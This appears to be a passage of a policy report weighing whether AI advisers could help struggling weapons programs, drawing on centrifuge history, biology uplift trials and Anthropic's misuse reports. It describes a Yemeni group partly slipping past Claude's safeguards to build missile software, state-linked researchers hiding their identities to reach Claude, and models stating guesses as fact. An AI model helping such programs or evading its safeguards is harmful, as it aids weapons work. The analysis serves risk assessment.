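*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Scott Kemp, who teaches at MIT and once advised the US State Department, studied about 20 national centrifuge programs, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and drew on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. He found that centrifuge technology had changed little since the 1960s while ordinary industry had improved, so work that was once difficult had become fairly easy.

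Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports an expert's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thought many or most developing countries could now do the same. If he is right, a small team can learn the necessary tacit knowledge as it works, and a visiting expert mainly saves it time.

In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the hard part is knowing how to run a research and development program. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions, held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. He and Braut-Hegghammer therefore largely agree about Libya. Both also agree with Hymans that organisation matters more than access to technology, but Hymans draws the comforting conclusion that most such programs will fail, while Kemp thinks only a small number will.

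Kemp's more general claim warrants some caution. The countries that built centrifuges on their own include Italy and Sweden, which had far more industry than Libya. A list of countries that built centrifuges also omits any that tried but gave up early and left no trace. And a country with a working centrifuge still has much to do before it has a plant that makes enough material for a bomb, as Iraq's experience shows.

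Montgomery and Kemp disagree about how hard the work is, but neither gives much support to the idea that advice would rescue struggling programs. If Montgomery is right, the missing knowledge is hard to pass on, and AI will have trouble conveying it. If Kemp is right, competent states can manage without an adviser, and incompetent ones have problems that an adviser can't solve. AI would then mainly speed up competent teams that would have succeeded anyway. That could still be dangerous, since a delay of several years gives other governments time to discover a program and act against it.

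### How an AI adviser differs from a visiting expert

The table compares the two kinds of adviser. The entries for AI describe such an adviser in principle, not the accuracy of any particular model.

| | Visiting expert | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Comes for a time, then leaves | Available at any hour |
| Cost | High, and the program may also have to buy equipment | Low |
| Discretion | May talk to inspectors later | Leaves no human witness, though a company may keep records |
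| Breadth | Usually deep knowledge of one field | Some knowledge of many fields |
| Unwritten experience | Has it, but may withhold it | Has only what people recorded or what it can work out |
| Hands and presence | Can demonstrate, and can see what staff overlook | Depends on what staff report or photograph |
| Authority | Has made the technology work before | Leaders and staff can easily ignore it |

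The value of constant availability, seemingly the largest advantage, depends on how fast the staff work. Suppose a team needs fresh advice after every month's worth of work, and an expert visits once every three months. A fully staffed team works for one month and then waits for two, so an adviser who is always available would triple its pace. If only a third of the staff turn up, a month's worth of work takes three months. The expert is back just as they finish, and constant availability gains them nothing. These numbers are invented, but Libya, whose foreign expert was around for about a decade, looks much more like the second team.

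Secrecy may matter more. In 2003 Libya gave inspectors a timeline that omitted its early meetings with Khan, and the IAEA learned of them in 2007 from members of his network. Any human adviser could become a witness in the same way, and suppliers leave paperwork. A program that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have no outside adviser for inspectors to interview. It would still have to buy materials and equipment, though, and much of the evidence against Libya came from such purchases.

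An AI adviser also has no centrifuges to sell, whereas Khan's network profited from large orders whether or not the customer could use them. Independent advice might have helped Libyan officials see that they were paying too much or buying far more than their staff could run. The officials might not have welcomed it, particularly any who were profiting from the deals. Libya's own scientific committee examined the first drawings in 1991, and Libya returned to the same supplier four years later.

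Broad knowledge would have been useful in Libya because so many of its problems had little to do with nuclear physics. A centrifuge specialist might have nothing to offer on unreliable electricity or a broken photocopier, while staff could at least have consulted a general-purpose model about them. But somebody would still have had to do the repairs, which a visiting expert could help with. Somebody would also have had to tell the model about problems a visitor could notice in person, such as absent staff.

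The visitors to Stepnogorsk were also credible because they had made the weapon before. Such credibility can matter a great deal, as it did for the Glasgow physicists in Collins's sapphire study. The same advice from an AI may be less persuasive to a frustrated team deciding whether to carry on, or to a leader deciding whether to wait.

Over a longer period, AI might help a country like Libya more by training people than by troubleshooting, because Libya's basic problem was a shortage of trained people. Training would still be slow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites interviews from the 1990s in which American weapons scientists estimated that it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a nuclear weapons physicist. Even if AI shortened this considerably, Libya would first have needed to find more physicists and motivate them to come to work.

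## How well does AI troubleshoot, and does it help trained people more than novices?

An AI adviser could have helped Libya only if it could work out why things failed. Developers and outside researchers have tested this ability many times, mostly in biology. The best models beat specialists on written questions about failed experiments, but they have helped people working at a laboratory bench much less. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of the case most relevant to the claim, in which a trained team uses AI to find out why its own laboratory work keeps failing.

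### Troubleshooting on paper

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio uses to measure practical knowledge of virology, especially troubleshooting. Its 322 questions cover fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. Expert virologists who could use the internet but not AI scored 22% on average.

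The harsh scoring makes that result look worse than it is. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get all five statements in a question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). At 90% per statement, the score rises to 59%. So the gap between the experts and the best models, shown below, may come from a fairly modest difference in accuracy on single statements. The model scores come from the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models.

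| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 58% |

Scores have hardly moved since the spring of 2026. Anthropic changed how it runs the test during the year, which lowered one model's score by four points and raised another's by three, so small differences between the recent models mean little. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities in early 2025, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four knowledge benchmarks, this OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested. OpenAI released it to selected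 organisations in June 2026.

ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model understands laboratory protocols. Opus 4.5 scored 91% on the original multiple-choice version, which Anthropic reports is above the human baseline. On OpenAI's harder version, which asks for a written answer, GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44% in early 2026, against an expert baseline of 54%. The models differ, but the format probably explains much of the gap, because a multiple-choice question includes the right diagnosis in a list of options that a team with a failed experiment wouldn't have.

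OpenAI also has an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It intends them to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. Keeping the questions private stops models from learning the answers in training, but it also stops outsiders from checking how hard the questions are. The questions can only cover weak tacit knowledge, because somebody had to write down the answers.

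Developers often leave out details that readers need to compare such scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked published reports against a list of good reporting practices. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly followed 11 of the 20 practices that applied to its ProtocolQA test.

### Why a test answer is not a repaired experiment

A test question already includes the facts that matter, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to notice them first. The physicists in Collins's laser study didn't know that the position of one component mattered, so they would have been unlikely to mention it to an adviser. After getting an answer, they would still have had to rebuild the laser and see whether it fired.

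*Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026) draws on interviews with scientists whose experiments run on robots. They can no longer watch the work directly, so they look for faults in the machines' logs. Some failures don't appear there, so the scientists also need their bench experience and their knowledge of how a problem affects living material. An AI model that reads the same logs lacks the bench experience.

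Models can still improve real experiments when people test their suggestions and report the results. In work OpenAI published in December 2025, GPT-5 proposed changes to a harmless, standard reaction for joining pieces of DNA. Scientists ran the experiments and gave the results back to the model, and the best version was 79 times as efficient as the original. OpenAI chose the reaction partly because it has well-defined ingredients, involves no living cells and gives an easily measured result.

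This is good evidence that a model can suggest useful changes and learn from the results. However, the model was improving a reaction that already worked, so the task didn't test whether it could explain a failure. The conditions were also much better than in many weapons programs. Aum's biologists couldn't agree on whether their product was harmful, so their reports would have given a model little to learn from.

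Scientists at Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, also used GPT-5 to help make proteins without living cells. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that they ran more than 36,000 experiments and beat the previous best result by 40%, though he stresses that the AI did not achieve this alone. A secret program with one laboratory and a few trusted staff can't absorb as many wrong suggestions as a team that runs that many experiments.

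### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial of AI's help with practical laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five tasks, with no teacher and unlimited attempts. Three of the tasks used a harmless virus to model the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

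Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show much either way. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%.

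The participants with AI did get further before they stopped, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could be due to chance, although it was clearer among people who attended nearly every session.

The novices had trouble getting good advice and recognising bad advice. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Although a photograph can show a fault that a beginner wouldn't think to describe, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and over the eight weeks the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping.

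Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would get more from the same models because they can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers. That is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Among the participants, who were all beginners or close to it, previous biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells.

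An earlier pilot had more encouraging results but only ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recruited staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. The task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had succeeded.

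If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the first one would appear about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so even the group without AI had some skilled assistance.

In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, although its long answers slowed people down. A trained technician would have noticed at once that the button was missing and ignored the instruction. Beginners can catch an error like that too, but they are unlikely to notice a wrong quantity.

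### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with several AI models or with only the internet. The ten without a science background did tasks under both conditions, while the 47 with a technical background each worked under one.

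Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. They report that it made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. On the VCT, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for virologists. Novices with AI beat the expert average on three of the four benchmarks that had one.

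The experts in those comparisons had no AI, so the results can't show whether AI would help experts more or less than novices. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many of the benchmarks, the models alone scored higher than novices using them, so the novices must sometimes have ignored or spoiled good answers.

In one long virology task, novices with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the paper the task was based on, and they think this removed most of AI's advantage. A mistake in the instructions and some model refusals may also have affected the result. If the paper was the main reason, much of AI's benefit to novices in the other tasks may have come from finding and selecting information. A program with trained staff probably has the key papers already, so it would need a different kind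 of help.

AI helped much more in the computer study than in the laboratory trial. Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The nature of the work is a more likely explanation, though the studies also differed in their participants and in how they measured success.

### Biologists with doctorates write a plan

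The main published trials with trained people come from Anthropic, which uses them to assess its own models. It asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus by a published method. Graders scored each protocol and checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Nobody tested the protocols in a laboratory.

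In a protocol-writing trial, ten biologists who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on average as eleven who had only the internet. In earlier trials the ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The protocols written with Opus 4.5 still contained an average of 5.8 critical failures, so even the higher-scoring group did not produce a workable plan. Anthropic also warns that skill at writing a protocol may be a poor predictor of success in the laboratory.

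In the trial of Mythos Preview, twelve biologists used the new model, ten used Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. The new model also made five attempts by itself. Each participant could work for up to 16 hours. Anthropic reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two, and no protocol was complete. The groups were small, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.5 had done in a trial that ran a day longer.

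The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists it helped. The biologists' training evidently added little to the written plan, though it might help more in a laboratory, where they could use their hands and see the results.

A protocol with four fatal mistakes will fail if followed as written. It may be more useful to a team that can test it, correct it and try again, which the participants couldn't do. But when a procedure has several faults at once, fixing one may not visibly improve the result, so the team can't tell that the fix was right. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how well AI would help over months of repeated attempts.

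Troubleshooting often means telling people that their basic idea is wrong, and experts who tested Mythos Preview found it weak at this. It tended to build on flawed proposals instead of pointing out the flaws. It also tended to suggest complicated solutions over simple ones, and it stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Experts gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, which meant that it saved them significant time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A score of 3 would have meant that it was as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

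Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had some of the same faults. Anthropic reports that the model gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions and recovered poorly when users pointed out its mistakes. In one set of outside tests, it often noticed a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

### Can generalists catch up with specialists?

In a harmless exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours, and the graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

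Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better overall, although graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge. Specialists still noticed some technical problems that the model missed.

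Every team in both exercises had AI, so neither exercise measured uplift directly. The estimate of 72.5 days is the graders' opinion. Nobody tested the plans on real crops. With so few teams, the change between the exercises may reflect who took part.

Even so, these exercises are more relevant to struggling programs than the trials with novices. Aum put a virologist in charge of work on bacteria, and a small state may have plenty of biologists or engineers but few in the speciality it needs. The generalists in these exercises were likewise trained scientists who knew how research works. AI seems able to give such people much of the knowledge of a neighbouring speciality, at least on paper. Whether it can also replace a specialist's practical experience remains untested.

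### Do trained people gain more?

The oldest and most direct comparison of experts and novices is *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in which OpenAI tested 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students on questions about planning a biological attack. Half of each group used GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, AI raised average accuracy by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, but few later trials have given people of different skill levels the same tasks.

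More recent evidence in favour of trained people comes mostly from testers' observations:

- With Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model gave more capable help with chemistry to users who had more scientific expertise and skill in using AI.
- With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward into their plans. Some of these errors put quantities out by a factor of ten or more.
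- Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 generally produced plans that they rated as largely feasible. Anthropic's own science fellows, following similar instructions, produced plans rated as only marginally feasible.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experts rated their own scenarios and might have made good plans without AI. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5, while a control group of just three had only the internet. Anthropic reports a significant benefit, which shows that AI helped these chemists but not that it would have helped novices less.

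Some evidence suggests that AI doesn't help trained people more than novices. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. The crop exercises also suggest that AI helps generalists more than specialists. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt of MIT found that biologists with graduate training did slightly worse with AI on questions about an unfamiliar subject, although the difference could have been due to chance. Invented information misled some of them.

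These findings are consistent with each other if AI most helps people who know enough to judge an answer but not enough to come up with it themselves. That describes a trained person in a neighbouring field better than a novice or a leading specialist. This roughly matches Wiblin's S-shaped curve. But the evidence comes from small trials, most of them run by the company that made the model, and none was designed to locate the middle of the curve.

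### Relative gain and final level

Part of the disagreement about who gains more comes from different ways of measuring the gain. On the VCT, a novice and a virologist who both copied every answer from Mythos 5.1 would both score 58%. The novice would gain 53 points and the virologist 36, because the novice started lower. Any test on which a model outperforms its users will tend to show the largest gains for the weakest users, as long as they trust the model.

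Laboratory work is different because the user also has to carry out the advice. Suppose that, without AI, a novice has a 10% chance of diagnosing a failed experiment correctly and a 20% chance of carrying out the repair, which gives a 2% chance of doing both. If a trained person's chances are 40% and 90%, their chance of doing both is 36%.

Now suppose AI raises the chance of a correct diagnosis to 50% for the novice and 60% for the trained person. The novice's chance of a successful repair rises fivefold to 10%, and the trained person's rises by half to 54%. In absolute terms the trained person gains more, 18 percentage points against the novice's eight. AI improves the novice's diagnosis much more in this invented example, but the trained person still gains more successful repairs because the novice usually fails at the repair even with a correct diagnosis.

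Relative gain and final level can also give different impressions of the published trials. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 is lower than Anthropic's 1.97, but the first refers to the chance of completing a physical task and the second to marks for a written plan, so neither can be converted into the other. For a state program that wants one working process, the final level matters more. A program whose success rate rises from two attempts in ten to four has made a large practical gain, but a plan that improves from nine fatal faults to six still fails.

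### The missing trial

A literature review in May 2026 found no trial that measured how much AI helps trained people with wet-lab work, and none seems to have appeared since. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) observed ten trained scientists using Claude on their own data, which is closer to normal scientific work than answering a set question. But the scientists were doing computer analysis, and there was no comparison group without AI.

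A trial with experts would be difficult to run. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR says expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the research is new. Studies of dual-use work also need more careful oversight. METR wants researchers to start testing designs for expert trials now, before they need the answers urgently.

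Researchers can test troubleshooting without doing new or dangerous research. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making a harmless task harder by limiting the time, leaving out some supplies or mislabelling samples, so that participants face a problem that is hard to diagnose without AI. They had novices in mind, but researchers could give the same problem to experienced technicians and compare the two groups. They would need a separate test of whether AI helps when colleagues hide mistakes from each other, as they did in the Iraqi and Aum programs.

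Both studies also used older models. The pilot at Los Alamos used o1, and participants in the larger trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025, though GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available before it ended. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several generations since then, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise in VCT scores from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 58% for Mythos 5.1 suggests that newer models would give better advice in a repeat of the trial. It doesn't show how much better the participants would do, since many of them struggled to use the advice they got.

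Public evidence is thinnest for nuclear work. Anthropic leaves testing its models in this area to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only summary results, and Anthropic doesn't publish them. Iraq and Libya both struggled for years to make centrifuges work, but no published trial has measured whether AI would help engineers with that kind of problem.

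## Has a struggling program been seen using AI to find its faults?

The closest public example involves conventional rockets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to work out why.

### A failed test in Yemen

The group was working on the guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once. One copy wrote software, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all of them.

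In some ways the case fits the claim well. The group was far past the novice stage. It already had the hardware and knew how to use it, and it had tested something it built and needed to explain why it failed. It also had better feedback than Aum's biologists, who released their product over Tokyo and then argued about what had gone wrong.

But the public account doesn't show whether Claude found the fault or whether a later test went better. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service, but says it could see only part of the program. Even a successful later test would not prove that Claude had helped, because the group's own engineers may have been studying the same failure. Measuring uplift would require knowing how long the group would have taken without Claude.

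Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had used Claude to help build simulation tools that run without it. The ban probably left Anthropic unable to see the group's later work.

Anthropic doesn't name the group either. Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (The New York Times) that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, says only that the report "appears to point to" them. The news agency story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says Yemen Fighters Used Claude AI To Build Guided Rockets, Missiles* (2026), refers to "a group in Yemen" and mentions the Houthis as background. The group's identity affects how well the case fits. A cell inside a state-backed militia would count as part of a moderately resourced program,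 but it might also have been able to ask Iranian engineers, which would make Claude's contribution even harder to isolate.

These were conventional weapons, and Anthropic reports no sign that the group wanted nuclear, chemical or biological warheads for its missiles. The case is also a poor guide to biological programs. Much of the work on a guided weapon is software, which Claude can write and revise by itself, but people still have to do the experiments in a biological program. In controlled studies, AI has likewise helped novices much more with tasks at a computer than with work in a wet lab.

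### An extra pair of hands

Troubleshooting was a small part of the Yemeni group's use of Claude. Mostly, Claude did work that would otherwise have required more engineers. Anthropic describes five other cases involving conventional weapons, three in China and two in Russia, where the main benefit also seems to have been saved labour.

One user, whom Anthropic links to a Chinese defence manufacturer, produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile expert. A small freelance team in Russia, which claimed state funding that Anthropic couldn't verify, had Claude write software for military drones. Another Russian user, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to look for suppliers and draft purchasing documents. AI can evidently do some of the office work of purchasing, although in Aum's case supply problems looked like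 something a technical adviser could do little about.

This changes the comparison with Libya a little. An adviser who only answers questions could not have relieved Libya's shortage of capable people, but a model that does the work itself can replace some missing staff for desk work, though not for hands-on repairs.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a companion study, says that real users are already "successfully using models for this kind of work". That is true if success means getting usable software or documents, but the published cases don't yet show success with finished weapons. The only live firing among them appears to have failed. The study also says that materials and manufacturing equipment will remain important constraints for now.

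### Five biologists' accounts

Anthropic also describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and withholds the names of their institutions and countries. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, the company suspected in every case that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, had deliberately hidden their identities and locations, or both.

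| Subject | Setting | What Claude did | How much help, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Safeguards blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents | Editorial help, with no overall estimate |
| Bird flu | A credible institution outside the United States | Helped to plan studies, analyse data and write up results over several weeks | "Limited", and mostly clerical |
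| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A state-associated laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No overall estimate |
| Animal venoms | A state-supported research program | Helped to catalogue toxins and design new ones on a computer | No overall estimate |
| Other toxins | A national public research program | Helped with computer design work and quarterly progress reports | No overall estimate |

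The first two projects were Anthropic's most obvious concern because they involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such research can help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains early, but it can also create a dangerous strain. The other three projects had more reassuring stated aims. The orthopoxvirus application aimed to weaken a virus, and the venom researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants. The last researcher also described mostly medical goals, but told Claude to keep the identities of some toxins and proteins vague in the progress reports.

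Anthropic gives a clear estimate of uplift only for the bird flu case. Safeguards on its better models had limited that researcher to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that a stronger model would have helped substantially more. "Clerical" seems the wrong word for some of this help, which included suggesting studies and advising on their design. Anthropic says that across all the dual-use research it has seen, Claude's assistance ranges from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration".

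The orthopoxvirus application is probably nearer the top of that range. In only an hour, Claude supplied its central hypothesis, the design of the experiments and the plans for what to do if they went wrong. But nobody has reported whether the laboratory got the grant or whether the experiments would have worked. The doctoral biologists in Anthropic's own trials wrote better plans with Claude, but those plans still contained several mistakes that would have made them fail.

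None of the five accounts describes a team whose experiments kept failing. The researchers wanted proposals, designs, analyses and reports. The bird flu researcher came closest to troubleshooting, using Claude to help interpret experiments and choose the next ones, but Anthropic thought the project was at a very early stage. The cases are stronger evidence that competent scientists in state institutions want to use AI than that AI can fix a struggling program. They are consistent with Kemp's work on centrifuges, which suggests that outside help mainly speeds up people who could have managed without it.

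Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic has not published how many. McPhillips describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which overstates the finding. Anthropic thinks its cases show that state-linked users are doing serious dual-use research and regularly get around its access controls. It does not treat them as a sign that a biological threat aided by Claude is close.

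### Weapons programs or ordinary science?

Some readers made stronger claims than Anthropic had. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated as fact that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, though he found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

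Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons program from the published facts (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). He noted that all the pathogens concerned are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the American military also funds infectious disease research. To judge a project, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons program.

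Koblentz says the researchers' secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program but might equally come from scientists who want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues already get.

The vague progress reports, which hide the subject of the research, seem to be stronger evidence of weapons work than the disguised locations, but they still fall well short of proof. Suppose that 2% of the scientists who use Claude from blocked countries work for weapons programs. All scientists in those countries have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on, so learning that one of them did so leaves the probability at 2%. If 80% of the weapons scientists also hide the subject of their research, and only 20% of the others do, the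 probability for a scientist who hides it rises to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196), or about 7.5%. These numbers are invented, and a different starting figure would change the result a great deal.

The scientists' own intentions might not show whether their work serves a weapons program either. Anthropic says that the Soviet biological weapons program employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A sincere scientist asking about a vaccine could therefore be part of a weapons program without knowing it, and no AI company could tell from the conversation.

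Koblentz's reading is the safer one on the public evidence. Weber supports his own reading by saying that Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons, but Anthropic hasn't said whether any of the five scientists work in those countries. Weber may have other reasons that he hasn't made public. He wants developers to limit the most capable tools to trusted researchers.

### How far to trust one company's account

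Almost everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic. Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, both read the report before publication and took it seriously, but reading it would not have let them check the conversations behind it. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names because identifying them could expose them to harm. That is a fair reason, but without the names nobody else can look up the publications and funding that Koblentz would want to see.

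The company has also faced doubts before. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* follows several earlier threat reports, and *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes how independent experts reacted to one about hacking. The experts did not think AI had given the attackers much that was new. How much difference AI made is also the hardest thing to judge in the Yemeni and biological cases.

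Anthropic had something to gain from publicity. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and dramatic cases can make a company look vigilant and its product look powerful. But in its report, the company also admits that its safeguards let some of the Yemeni group's requests through, and that the operator of the service behind the chikungunya case was back within days of losing its accounts. These unflattering admissions make the basic facts more believable, though they don't make the estimates of uplift any more precise.

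Anthropic chose the cases because they were "the most notable and novel" it had found, so they are very weak evidence of how common such use is. AI may also now be able to do more than the cases show, because nobody in the weapons or biology cases used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic says its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

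The lack of a confirmed biological, chemical or nuclear program in the report is only weak evidence that such programs aren't using AI. The report has no section on chemical or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic can report only the Claude users it catches. A government that ran an open-weight model inside a closed laboratory would not appear in Anthropic's records, and a government with a secret weapons program has a strong reason to work that way. One of the Chinese users in the conventional weapons cases was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

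### What others have disclosed

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, but the ones that have drawn attention recently are about other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, whose abuses included scams, hacking, covert propaganda and control of populations by authoritarian governments. It found that users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, and don't gain new offensive abilities from it. That resembles the labour-saving in Anthropic's weapons cases, but propaganda and rockets are too different for the comparison to tell us much.

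A later edition, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the work, and a program could look harmless to all of them.

OpenAI's disclosures in August and October 2026 were again about propaganda. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operators in the October case used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. The toxin researcher in Anthropic's last biology case also had AI help with progress reports. Employees of a state program may well use AI for paperwork before they trust it with a technical problem. A frightened or lazy employee could also use it to make poor results sound better, as Iraq's scientists did without AI.

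The nearest thing to a weapons disclosure from OpenAI came through the press. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into questions people asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Nothing in Pearl's summary suggests an organised program, and the episode is more relevant to the usual worry about individuals.

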